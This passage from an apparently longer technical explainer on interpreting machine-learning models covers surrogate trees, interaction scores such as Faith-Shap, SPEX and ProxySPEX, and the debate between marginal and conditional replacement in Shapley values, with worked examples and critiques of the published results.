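A flexible surrogate needs more perturbations because it has more to estimate. A linear fit uses every perturbation to estimate every coefficient, whereas a tree estimates each leaf only from the perturbations that reach it. LORE's 1,000 perturbations would leave about 31 per leaf in a full tree of depth five. Adding leaves never worsens a tree's fit to its training perturbations, so a better fit means little unless it also holds on new ones.

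More flexible surrogates are also harder to read. Sig-LIME, a 2024 method for signals, uses a random forest as the surrogate. A random forest can capture complicated interactions, but it is the kind of model that people use LIME to explain. Even a single tree involves this trade-off. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) approximated a boosted ensemble of trees with one tree of depth three, which matched the ensemble's predictions on 92.1% of held-out records. They note that a deeper tree would have higher fidelity but give more complex rules.

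However, a reader doesn't have to see the whole tree. On the credit data, LORE's trees had an average depth of about four, but their rules had only about two conditions. A surrogate for one input can also be smaller than one for the entire dataset. On the reoffending data, LORE's trees had an average depth of 4.7, while a single tree for all inputs had a depth of 12 and was less faithful.

Short rules may still be hard to understand or use correctly. Guidotti and colleagues argue that their rules are more comprehensible than LIME's weights, but they support this with an example and leave experiments with people to future work. Readers may also place too much confidence in exact thresholds. State and colleagues trained two trees of depth three on separate halves of the same census data, and used each to explain why the same person was predicted to earn at most $50,000. The two rules were identical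 except for the upper limit on capital gains, which was 5,095.5 in one and 5,119 in the other, so a gain of 5,100 would satisfy only the second rule.

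## Measuring the joint effects of features

Interaction scores describe interactions as numbers rather than as the chains of conditions used in trees and rules. The scores rely on the same deletions as LIME and SHAP, but apply to pairs and larger groups of features as well as single ones.

### Two features joined by AND or OR

An AND model of two features outputs 1 only if both are present, and an OR model outputs 1 if at least one is. Both models output 1 for an input with both features.

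| Features kept | AND model | OR model | Average of the two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | ½ |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Deleting one feature changes the AND model's output from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each feature a score of 1. Deleting one feature leaves the OR model's output at 1, so occlusion gives each feature a score of 0. Each feature's Shapley value is ½ in both models, because the output rises by 1 when the second feature is added to the AND model or the first is added to the OR model, and each feature is added first in half of the orderings.

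The pairwise interaction separates the two models. It is the output with both features, minus the output with each one alone, plus the output with neither:

$$v(\{1,2\})-v(\{1\})-v(\{2\})+v(\varnothing)$$

This gives $1-0-0+0=+1$ for AND and $1-1-1+0=-1$ for OR. The interaction is positive when the features' joint effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when it is smaller, as with "superb" and "excellent" in a review where either word alone is enough for a positive prediction. For the sickness score, the interaction between fever and cough is $2-5-5+0=-8$.

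An additive score cannot make this distinction. It has to divide an output of 1 between two features that the model treats alike, so each feature gets ½ in both models. Fitting a line to all four masks also gives slopes of ½ and ½ for both models, and only the intercept differs. As the last column of the table shows, the average of the two models is exactly additive, with each feature contributing ½. An additive score captures only this shared part. It misses that, when just one feature is present, the AND model is ½ below the average and the OR model is ½ above it.

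Occlusion does give the two models different scores, but only because its scores don't have to add up to the output. They add up to 2 for AND and 0 for OR. Each model also gets the same scores as a simpler one. AND gets 1 and 1, as would a model that just adds the two features, and OR gets 0 and 0, as would a model that ignores both.

### Expanding the output over all subsets

With more than two features, one can give every subset its own coefficient. The Möbius transform does this by adding and subtracting the outputs for all the smaller sets inside a subset $S$:

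$$a(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T)\qquad\qquad v(S)=\sum_{R\subseteq S}a(R)$$

The formula on the right recovers the model's output for any mask by adding up the coefficients of all the subsets that the mask keeps in full. The sickness score has coefficients of 5 for fever, 5 for cough and −8 for the pair, so a patient with both symptoms gets $5+5-8=2$. Shapley values divide each coefficient equally among the features in its subset. Fever therefore gets $5-4=1$, as before.

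The Fourier transform uses the same outputs but asks a different question about each subset, namely whether the mask keeps an odd or an even number of its features:

$$v(m)=\sum_{k}(-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle}F(k)\qquad\qquad F(k)=\frac{1}{2^M}\sum_{m}(-1)^{\langle m,k\rangle}v(m)$$

Here $m$ is the mask, $k$ is a list of ones and zeros that marks a subset, and $\langle m,k\rangle$ is how many of that subset's features the mask keeps. $M$ is still the number of features.

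| Coefficient | AND, Möbius | OR, Möbius | AND, Fourier | OR, Fourier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty set | 0 | 0 | ¼ | ¾ |
| Each single feature | 0 | 1 | −¼ | −¼ |
| The pair | 1 | −1 | ¼ | −¼ |

The single-feature Fourier coefficients are the same for both models, for the same reason that the fitted slopes are.

Möbius coefficients are easier to interpret than Fourier coefficients, because each one applies only when all the features in its group are present, but they are harder to estimate. If every output carries independent noise of the same size, the Möbius coefficient of a ten-feature subset combines 1,024 noisy outputs and is 32 times as noisy as a single output. A Fourier coefficient averages over all the outputs, which reduces the noise. An analyst can therefore estimate the Fourier coefficients first and then convert them to Möbius coefficients.

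### Choosing an interaction score

A Möbius coefficient measures what a group of features does when every other feature is deleted. For a sentence, that means a few words surrounded by blanks. The Shapley interaction index instead averages the group's interaction over all the sets of other features that could be present:

$$I(S)=\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus S}\frac{|T|!\,(M-|S|-|T|)!}{(M-|S|+1)!}\;\Delta_S v(T),\qquad \Delta_S v(T)=\sum_{L\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|L|}\,v(T\cup L)$$

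When $S$ is a pair of features, $\Delta_S v(T)$ is the pairwise interaction from the AND and OR example, measured with the features in $T$ also present. When $S$ is a single feature, the whole formula becomes the Shapley value.

The index's single-feature scores are Shapley values, which already add up to the difference between the prediction and the output with all features deleted. Adding the interaction scores therefore makes the total too high or too low. The total should be 1 for both the AND and OR models, but the AND model's scores (½, ½ and +1) add up to 2, and the OR model's (½, ½ and −1) add up to 0.

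*Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) builds on the fact that Shapley values are also the solution of a weighted regression. KernelSHAP fits a linear model, while Faith-Shap fits a polynomial that includes products of up to $\ell$ features and uses its coefficients as the scores. With $\ell=2$, the AND model gets 0 for each feature and 1 for their product, and the OR model gets 1 for each feature and −1 for their product. Both sets of scores add up to 1.

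Four properties uniquely determine the Shapley value for single features: linearity, symmetry, a score of zero for features that do nothing, and scores that add up to the correct total. But several indices for interactions satisfy all four. Tsai and colleagues proved that Faith-Shap is the only one that also solves a weighted regression of this kind. The Shapley-Taylor index's scores also add up to the correct total, but it assigns as much of that total as possible to the largest groups allowed.

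Faith-Shap's scores can look strange when the model contains interactions among more features than the polynomial includes. For example, a model might output 1 only if three features are all present, while the analyst computes scores only for single features and pairs.

| Index | Each single feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | ⅓ | ½ | 2½ |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | ⅓ | 1 |
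| Faith-Shap | −⅙ | ½ | 1 |

Faith-Shap fits the model best of the three. The sum of its scores is off from the output by ⅙ when one or two features are present, while the Shapley-Taylor sum is off by ⅓ for every pair. But no feature in this model lowers the output, so it would be wrong to read Faith-Shap's score of −⅙ as evidence against the prediction.

### Why the cost explodes

As with Shapley values, computing these indices exactly requires the model's output for all $2^M$ masks. For a hundred features, that would take about $10^{30}$ model calls.

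Sampling masks solves only part of the problem, because the number of possible interactions also grows rapidly with the number of features. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs and about 79 million groups of up to five. Faith-Shap's regression has one coefficient per group, so it can't go far beyond pairs on a long text. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard benchmarks for interaction scores had at most 20 features.

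Large language models routinely receive inputs with hundreds or thousands of words. Explaining their outputs requires an assumption about which interactions exist. SPEX (Spectral Explainer) assumes that interactions are sparse (only a few Fourier coefficients are large) and that the large coefficients involve few features.

### SPEX: masks that work like a code

SPEX designs its masks, rather than choosing them independently at random, so that it can identify the subsets with large coefficients from the outputs without checking each subset in turn.

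1. *Build a family of masks.* SPEX draws eight random masks and combines them in every possible way, which gives 256 masks. An entry in a combined mask is one if an odd number of the masks in the combination have a one there.
2. *Query and transform.* It runs the model on all 256 and takes the Fourier transform of the outputs. Each of the 256 results is the sum of a large number of the model's own Fourier coefficients. If only a few coefficients are large, most of these sums contain at most one of them.
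3. *Flip some entries.* To find out which subset a large sum comes from, SPEX flips the same few entries in all 256 masks and queries the model again. This reverses the sign of a coefficient if its subset contains an odd number of the flipped features. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", flipping only the entry for "never" would reverse the coefficient of the pair "never" and "fails" but not that of "acting".
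4. *Decode.* After several dozen such flips, each subset has its own pattern of signs. SPEX takes the flips from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code from digital communications. A standard decoder can then compute the subset from its signs, even if smaller coefficients have corrupted some of them. The published settings suit subsets of up to about five features.
5. *Subtract and repeat.* SPEX does all this with three families of masks. When it identifies a coefficient in one family, it subtracts that coefficient from the sums in all three, which can expose another one. It stops when it finds nothing new.

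The method builds the surrogate from the coefficients it finds. Finding them takes 31,488 model calls for an input with 93 to 215 features (3 families of 256 masks, with 41 versions of each) and 43,008 for about 1,000 to 2,000 features. The number of calls grows slowly with the length of the input, but it is high even for the shorter inputs.

### What SPEX achieved on text

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on three tasks:

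- Sentiment: 160 film reviews, with words as the features. The model was DistilBERT, a small text classifier.
- HotpotQA: 100 questions whose answers require combining sentences from several Wikipedia articles, with sentences as the features.
- DROP: 100 questions that require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph, with words as the features.

They used a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 for both question-answering tasks. The output to explain was the probability the model assigned to its original answer after they removed some of the text.

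Kang and colleagues measured fidelity by R² on 10,000 new random masks per input. A negative R² means the surrogate predicts worse than always guessing the average output. Faith-Banzhaf is a variant of Faith-Shap that gives every mask the same weight. For both methods, the table shows the best result across the interaction sizes they could run, and a dash means they could not run any size.

| Task | Features | SPEX | LIME | SHAP | Faith-Shap | Faith-Banzhaf |
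|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 8–15 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment | 32–63 | 0.93 | 0.67 | −0.25 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Sentiment | 256–511 | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 | – | – |
| Sentiment | 1,024–2,047 | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 | – | – |
| DROP | 32–63 | 0.58 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 | 0.55 | 0.46 | −0.23 | – | – |
| HotpotQA | 8–15 | 0.87 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
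| HotpotQA | 16–31 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 | – | – |

SPEX beat LIME on every task and length. The gap was largest on short HotpotQA inputs, which makes sense because the questions need several sentences at once. SPEX did about as well as Faith-Banzhaf where both could run, except on HotpotQA inputs of 16 to 31 sentences, where it did worse. Its advantage over Faith-Banzhaf is that it can still run on long inputs.

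I wouldn't take SHAP's very poor scores as proof that its attributions are wrong. The test masks delete about half of the features, whereas KernelSHAP gives most weight to masks that keep almost everything or almost nothing, so its coefficients measure something different. LIME is the fairer comparison, since it scored about as well as a linear model fitted to the same kind of masks the test uses.

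The test masks also limit what a high R² means. A 500-word review with 250 random words blanked out is barely readable and very different from the original. A surrogate that predicts the classifier's output on such texts may not describe how the classifier behaves on the original review.

Kang and colleagues also ran a deletion test, which keeps inputs closer to the original because it deletes only the top-ranked features. On long inputs, deleting the features SPEX ranked highest changed the output more than deleting those ranked highest by any single-feature method. On short reviews, SPEX did only about as well as methods that score pairs of features.

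HotpotQA has human labels for the sentences needed to answer each question. SPEX's top ten interactions matched these labels better than Faith-Shap's and Faith-Banzhaf's did. In one case with 128 sentences, its highest-ranked group of three was exactly the three labelled sentences. This is encouraging, but a model can reach the right answer from other sentences, so matching the labels isn't quite the same as fidelity.

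Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail if the interactions aren't sparse, and that it may need too many model calls when each one is slow or expensive.

### ProxySPEX: letting trees find the interactions

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) cut the number of calls by making a further assumption. They noticed that when a large group of features has a large Fourier coefficient, its smaller subgroups usually do too. If "never", "fails" and "impress" matter together, then "never" and "fails" probably matter as a pair.

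They measured this by listing the subsets of features with the largest coefficients and calculating, for each one, what fraction of its own subsets with one feature fewer were also on the list. If the top four subsets are the empty set, {1}, {2} and {1, 3}, the first three score 1 and {1, 3} scores ½ because {3} is missing, so the average is ⅞. On film reviews and image captions, the average stayed above 80%. They calculated it from surrogates that SPEX had fitted, so it describes the interactions that SPEX can find.

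Decision trees learn this structure well because a tree splits on one feature before it splits on the next. ProxySPEX uses gradient-boosted trees, a sum of many trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones.

1. *Sample.* ProxySPEX draws masks uniformly at random.
2. *Query.* It records the language model's output for each.
3. *Fit.* It trains the boosted trees to predict the output from the mask, and chooses their settings by cross-validation.
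4. *Extract.* It computes the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly, working up from the leaves. At a split on feature $i$, it takes the coefficients of the two branches, $L$ and $R$. Half their sum becomes the coefficient without $i$, and half their difference becomes the one with $i$.
5. *Shorten.* It keeps only the largest coefficients, and sometimes refits them to the sampled outputs.

The extraction step is easy to check on the AND model. The tree splits on the first feature and, if it is present, on the second. The lower split has leaves 0 and 1, so its coefficients are ½ for the empty set and −½ for the second feature. Combining these with the upper split's other leaf, which is 0, gives ¼, −¼, −¼ and ¼, the same values as in the table of coefficients.

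Butler and colleagues used $\alpha M\log_2 M$ masks, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8. For 100 features, that is about 1,300 to 5,300 model calls. They repeated the three SPEX tasks on long inputs and added MS-COCO, a set of captioned photographs. For MS-COCO, the model was CLIP, which scores how well a caption fits an image, and the features were 48 image patches plus the words of the caption.

ProxySPEX reached the same fidelity as SPEX with about a tenth of the model calls on the reviews and the captioned photographs. It was only about three times faster for DistilBERT and five times faster for CLIP, because fitting the trees takes longer than decoding. Across the four tasks, its fidelity was about 15% to 25% higher than that of a linear model fitted with the lasso. As the number of masks grew, ProxySPEX kept improving after the linear model had stopped. SPEX matched the linear model only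 at the upper end of these budgets.

The comparison leaves out SHAP, which had already done badly in the SPEX tests, and Faith-Shap, which can't run on inputs this long. The samples are fairly small, with 20 reviews, and 50 inputs for each of the other tasks. The paper is also inconsistent about the question-answering models, since the main text lists one Llama model for HotpotQA and another for DROP, while the appendix lists a third for both.

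In a separate experiment, Butler and colleagues tested whether the interactions could help prune a language model. They treated 96 attention heads, the components that pass information between words, as features, and used 5,000 random deletions to learn which heads mattered for answering history questions. They then removed the heads that ProxySPEX rated least important. On questions that weren't used to choose the heads, the pruned model was more accurate than one pruned with the linear surrogate. This is good evidence that the interactions are real, since a surrogate that had only memorised its samples would not have helped on new questions.

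ProxySPEX fails when large interactions have no smaller ones among the same features. If the output depends only on whether an odd or even number of five features is present, splitting on any one of them does not change the average output, so the first split does not improve the trees' fit. In simulations with ten random five-feature interactions of this kind, the boosted trees performed poorly.

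Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, raise another objection: even if the extraction is exact, the results are the interactions of the trees and not of the model. Their method, ProxySHAP, adds an estimate of what the trees miss. If $\hat v$ is the trees' output, then

$$I(v)=I(\hat v)+I(v-\hat v)$$

because these indices are linear. ProxySHAP computes the first term exactly and estimates the second from the masks it has already sampled. Its exact computation also avoids a cost that grows exponentially with the depth of the trees in ProxySPEX. On 54 datasets, its scores were closer to the true interaction indices than those of ProxySPEX and of KernelSHAP-IQ, a regression method.

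The correction doesn't always help, because the noise in the estimate of the second term can exceed the error it removes. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for fewer than 30 features. With more features, correcting for interactions of up to $k$ features takes far more than $M^{k-1}$ calls. For groups of three among 100 features, that means far more than 10,000 calls, so a user explaining a long text would usually have to omit the correction.

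### How sparse are the interactions?

SPEX and ProxySPEX both depend on a few interactions accounting for most of the model's behaviour. Two papers support this. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) extracted interactions for 20 inputs in each combination of language model and dataset, and found that most were close to zero. However, thousands of tiny interactions could still add up to a large effect. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) checked for this by rebuilding the output for every possible mask from only the top 3% or 5% of interactions, and the error was very small.

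However, checking every mask is possible only for inputs with few features. For long inputs, the best evidence is still SPEX's own fidelity, which is less conclusive. For reviews of more than 1,000 words, SPEX kept 82 coefficients on average and explained 71% of the variation, a large share for such a short list. For DROP paragraphs of 512 words or more, it kept 36 and explained 55%. The remaining 45% could come from larger interactions that SPEX missed or from many small ones, in which case no short list would be faithful.

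### Labels for how a feature acts

The pairwise interaction separates AND from OR when both features are present, but not in general. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares an OR model whose two features are both high with an AND model whose first feature is high and second is low. Each feature has a 50% chance of being high in the data, and deleting a feature replaces its value with a random one from the data. The first feature is unnecessary in the OR model because the second is enough, and useless in the AND model because the second is low. The pairwise interaction is −0.25 in both cases.

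Oh's method distinguishes them by comparing the input with randomly drawn records. For each feature, it runs the model on the input, the input with that feature replaced, the random record, and the random record with only that feature taken from the input. It calculates three effects from these outputs.

| Effect of the first feature | OR, both high | AND, second feature low |
|---|---|---|
| On its own, added to a random record | 0.25 | 0.25 |
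| In context, added to the rest of the input | 0 | 0 |
| In context minus on its own | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Effect of the rest of the input without it | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| *Label* | *Redundant* | *Gated* |

Only the effect of the rest of the input differs. The method averages these effects over many random records and then gives each feature one of six labels:

- Inactive: the feature has no noticeable effect, either on its own or in context.
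- Standalone: its effect is about the same on its own and in context.
- Amplified: the other features strengthen its effect.
- Redundant: its effect is weaker in context, and the other features make up at least half of the loss.
- Gated: its effect is weaker in context, and the other features don't make up for it.
- Reversed: its effect in context has the opposite sign.

In a model of medical insurance charges, smoking on its own raised the prediction by an average of about $18,800 among smokers. The context added about $7,200 to this effect for smokers with a body-mass index of 30 or more and subtracted about $8,800 for the others. A single attribution would give each smoker one number without showing why the numbers differed.

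Oh also reports that the smoking effect in context correlates at 0.96 with the effect of switching a person's smoking status. This is weaker support than it looks, because replacing a yes-or-no value with a random one either leaves it unchanged or switches it. The two effects are therefore proportional among smokers and among non-smokers.

The tests with known answers are more informative. On models trained on artificial data, the method identified 74% of redundant cases and 76% of gated ones. A baseline that used only the signs and sizes of Shapley interaction scores identified none of either, but it had no rule for telling the two apart. When Oh applied the six-label rules to the Shapley scores, the results were as good as the new method's, with overall accuracy of 88% to 91% against 86% to 88%. So the labels are the useful part, and one can compute them from existing scores.

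The labels add information that SHAP values lack. On four real datasets, 45% to 57% of pairs of features with nearly equal SHAP values had different labels. These figures cover only the labels that stayed stable under resampling, about a quarter of the total. The labels depend on how large an effect must be to count as noticeable. On the artificial data, a threshold of 10% of the output's standard deviation gave labels that agreed with the true function in 95% of cases, but with a threshold of 1%, agreement fell to between 60% and 70%.

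The method needs about 300 model calls per feature at its default setting, and Oh tested it only on tables with up to 226 features. It uses marginal replacement by default, so it can still produce unrealistic records when features are correlated.

### Can people use a list of interactions?

ProxySPEX needs about 200 coefficients to match the fidelity of its full set of trees on the reviews and captioned photographs. That is a small fraction of the possible interactions, but still a lot to read for someone who wants to know why a model classified a review as negative. Kang and colleagues say going through interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues concede interactions are harder to read than single scores.

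A simple rule can also produce a long list of terms. If a classifier calls a review positive whenever it contains at least one of ten words, its Möbius form has 1,023 terms, each with coefficient +1 or −1. Butler and colleagues give a conversion to OR terms that would reduce the list to one term, but the analyst has to know to choose that form. Labeling a word "redundant" also captures the main point, but it doesn't identify the other nine words.

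None of these papers tested whether people make better decisions or predictions with interactions than with single scores. Oh states that he did no user study. Software can use the list of interactions without anyone reading it, as when an optimisation program chose which attention heads to prune.

One case shows how a person might use the results. Kang and colleagues altered the trolley problem, a well-known moral puzzle, so that the trolley was heading away from the people on the track and pulling the lever might cause strain because the reader hadn't stretched. Nobody needed to pull the lever, but GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, gave the wrong answer 92.1% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which Kang and colleagues took as a sign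 that the model was reacting to the familiar version of the puzzle. That explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it.

They did follow up on a result for Llama 3.2, which answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about stretching, even though that sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever. When they removed the sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8%.

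## What removing a correlated feature should mean

Interaction scores and Shapley values both depend on the values that replace deleted features. When features are correlated, the scores can change completely depending on whether the replacement values must be consistent with the features that are kept. Researchers have disagreed about this requirement since at least 2019, and better computation can't settle the disagreement because the two choices measure different things.

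### Two value functions

Let $x$ be the input, $X$ a random record from the data, $S$ the set of features kept and $\bar S$ the set of features deleted. Marginal and conditional replacement define the output $v(S)$ as

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]\qquad\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\mid X_S=x_S\bigr]$$

To delete features, marginal replacement substitutes values from randomly chosen records and averages the model's outputs. Conditional replacement does the same but uses only records that match the input on the features kept. Suppose we delete the body-mass index of a patient who is 1.80 m tall and weighs 50 kg. Marginal replacement might fill in 31, taken from another patient, while conditional replacement fills in 15.4, the only value that fits this height and weight.

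The Shapley formula is the same in both cases. Some papers call the results interventional and observational Shapley values, and others call them off-manifold and on-manifold.

Marginal replacement takes all the deleted features' values from the same record, so it preserves the correlations among them. Fully independent replacement, a cruder version, takes each value from a different record and so breaks those correlations too.

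### A model that ignores one of its features

Suppose the model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so it never uses $x_2$. Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $r$. Among records with a given $x_2$, the average of $x_1$ is $rx_2$.

| Features kept | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
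| $x_2$ only | 0 | $rx_2$ |
| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

With marginal replacement, adding $x_2$ never changes the output, so the attributions are $x_1$ and 0. With conditional replacement, averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12\bigl[(x_1-0)+(x_1-rx_2)\bigr]=x_1-\frac{rx_2}{2}\qquad\phi_2=\tfrac12\bigl[(rx_2-0)+(x_1-x_1)\bigr]=\frac{rx_2}{2}$$

If $r=0.9$ and both values are 1, marginal replacement gives $x_1$ and $x_2$ attributions of 1 and 0, while conditional replacement gives them 0.55 and 0.45. $x_2$ gets 0.45 because its value helps predict the output. Someone who knew only that $x_2=1$ would expect an output of 0.9.

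The difference is stranger at $x_1=0$ and $x_2=1$, where the model outputs its average, 0. Marginal replacement gives both features zero. Conditional replacement gives −0.45 to $x_1$ and 0.45 to $x_2$, because knowing $x_2$ raises the expected output and then knowing $x_1$ lowers it back to 0.

Correlation also shifts credit between features that the model does use. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) studies the model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), with standard normal features. Marginal replacement gives attributions of 1, 2 and 3 regardless of correlation. If only $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated, with correlation $\rho$, conditional replacement gives 1, $2+\rho/2$ and $3-\rho/2$. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the last two attributions both approach 2.5, although the coefficient of $x_3$ is 50% larger than that of $x_2$.

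### The case for conditional replacement

The main argument for conditional replacement has three steps.

1. If features are dependent, marginal replacement creates inputs that never or almost never occur.
2. Training data don't determine what the model should output for such inputs, so it has to extrapolate.
3. The Shapley formula uses those outputs, so the attributions partly reflect behaviour that no real input triggers.

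Chen and colleagues credit Frye and colleagues (2019) with the warning about impossible inputs. That same year, Aas and colleagues proposed drawing the deleted values from an estimated conditional distribution instead.

Step 1 holds even in the two-feature example. If $x_1=1$ and $r=0.9$, $x_2$ is between 0.03 and 1.77 in about 95% of real records, but marginal replacement draws $x_2$ from outside that range 55% of the time.

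How much extrapolation matters depends on the model. It does no harm for $f=x_1$, whose output is predictable even for impossible inputs, but a neural network or a large set of trees may output almost anything in regions without data.

Step 3 is easiest to see with two models that agree on all real data. Suppose two yes-or-no features always have the same value, which is 1 in half of the records. The models $x_1$ and $11x_1-10x_2$ then give the same output for every record.

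| Model, at the input (1, 1) | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | ½ and 0 | ¼ and ¼ |
| $11x_1-10x_2$ | 5½ and −5 | ¼ and ¼ |

Conditional replacement can't distinguish the two models because it uses only feature combinations that occur in the data. Marginal replacement gives the second model two very large attributions that almost cancel out. These attributions describe the model's formula correctly, but they would mislead someone who wanted to know what separates one real record from another. Relying on unrealistic inputs also makes explanations vulnerable to manipulation.

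### The case for marginal replacement

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend marginal replacement. Using the model $x_1$ from the last table, they object that conditional replacement gives $x_2$ half of the credit although the model ignores it. Sundararajan and Najmi had raised the same problem earlier in 2019. They proposed a requirement called Dummy, under which a feature gets zero credit if changing it never changes the model's output.

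With conditional replacement, a feature $x_2$ that contributes nothing to the model $f$ can still receive a nonzero Shapley value. Janzing and colleagues explain that Shapley values guarantee zero for a feature that contributes nothing to the value function $v$, which is not the same as contributing nothing to $f$. Keeping $x_2$ changes $v$ because $x_2$ carries information about $x_1$.

Janzing and colleagues take their positive argument from causal inference, which distinguishes between observing a value and setting it. If we observe that a patient weighs 120 kg, we also expect a high body-mass index. But if we type 120 into the model's weight field and leave the other fields alone, the index field doesn't change. They hold that explaining a model means describing what happens when someone sets its inputs, because the numbers in the fields cause the model's output, whatever the causal relationships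 in the patient's body.

Setting the inputs in $S$ leaves the others with their usual joint distribution, so in the notation of causal inference

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]=\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\bigr]$$

The right-hand side is marginal replacement, which Lundberg and Lee used only as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that it is the correct quantity, and that attempts to improve SHAP with better conditional estimates make it worse.

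Another disadvantage of conditional replacement is that its results depend on which unused features the analyst includes. Suppose the model is still $x_1$ and the analyst adds nine exact copies of $x_1$ that the model never reads. Each of the ten features then gets a tenth of the credit. Marginal replacement gives $x_1$ all the credit, however many copies there are.

The argument from intervention is convincing if the question is how the program responds to its inputs, but it doesn't remove the problem of extrapolation. Being able to run the program on an impossible combination of inputs doesn't make the output relevant to a real patient.

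### Loans, genes and mortality

Chen and colleagues think both kinds of replacement are legitimate and that the choice should depend on the purpose. They call marginal replacement "true to the model" and conditional replacement "true to the data", and they tested each on a task meant to suit it.

The first task was to help people who were refused a loan by a bank. Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression to predict default, using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. For each applicant, they ranked the features by attribution, then set up to ten of them to their averages, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster when they ranked the features by marginal attribution.

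This result follows from the mathematics. For a linear model, the marginal attribution of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is its coefficient and $\mu_i$ its average. This equals the drop in the output from setting the feature to its average. A logistic regression is linear in the log odds, so no other ranking could have done better. The test shows that marginal attributions measure the effect of setting features to their averages, but not that real applicants would benefit from them, because an applicant who pays off a debt may change several other features at the same time.

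The second task was to find genes that affect how a cancer responds to drugs. Chen and colleagues took real gene-expression data from leukaemia patients, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated the drug response as the sum of those genes' expression levels plus noise. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a group of correlated ones and drop the rest. Conditional attributions recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal attributions did, because they attributed some of the prediction to genes that the lasso had dropped.

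However, changing the model can also provide this benefit. When Chen and colleagues used an elastic net, which tends to keep correlated genes together, marginal attributions recovered more true genes than with the lasso. A biologist could therefore train a model that spreads weight across correlated genes and explain it with marginal replacement. Either replacement can still give credit to a suppressor variable, which carries no information about the outcome by itself but lets the model correct another feature.

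Crediting features that a model doesn't use can help an analyst look for hidden bias. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model didn't use body-mass index, so marginal replacement gave it no credit. Conditional replacement gave it a noticeable share because it is correlated with the features in the model. Conditional attributions could similarly reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive feature that its developers left out. Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can also find such stand-ins.

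They consider marginal replacement the better choice for most explanations because the usual aim is to explain a particular model. That seems right for linear models, where extrapolation is harmless, and all their examples are linear. They don't show that it holds for flexible models with strongly correlated features, where the two methods differ most.

### Taking cause and effect into account

Conditional replacement ignores which feature causes which. If smoking causes lung damage, then knowing about the damage raises the expected amount of smoking, so the damage gets credit for an effect of smoking. Marginal replacement fails to credit smoking for the effect it has on the output through lung damage.

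Causal Shapley values, which Heskes and colleagues introduced in 2020, model interventions on features in the world instead of on the program's inputs, so setting a feature also changes the features it causes, but not the ones that cause it. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye and colleagues introduced the same year, keep conditional replacement but average only over feature orderings in which causes come before their effects.

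van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, use asymmetric values for medical predictions. They consider genes ($G$), disease state ($D$) and other patient characteristics ($C$), where genes affect disease state. Of the six possible orders, only $GDC$, $GCD$ and $CGD$ put genes before disease state, and each gets a weight of ⅓. The attribution of disease state is therefore

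$$\phi_D=\tfrac13\bigl[v(\{G,D\})-v(\{G\})\bigr]+\tfrac23\bigl[v(\{G,C,D\})-v(\{G,C\})\bigr]$$

It measures only what disease state adds once the genes are known, and it credits the genes with the effect they have through the disease.

If a model uses only disease state, giving credit to the genes correlated with it requires conditional replacement. Marginal replacement draws disease state without regard to the genes, so the genes get zero credit whatever order the features are replaced in.

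Van de Wiel and colleagues' main example is a dataset of 845 people with colorectal cancer. Researchers often judge the importance of genes by adding them to a model that already includes clinical features and measuring how much it improves. The improvement is often small, partly because disease state already carries some of the genes' effect. In a simulation with four features, van de Wiel and colleagues measured how much of the explained variation each feature accounted for. For the same simulated patients, the genes were half as important as disease state with ordinary Shapley values and twice as important with asymmetric ones. The ranking reversed because asymmetric values attribute the genes' indirect effect, through disease state, to the genes.

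### Edges instead of features

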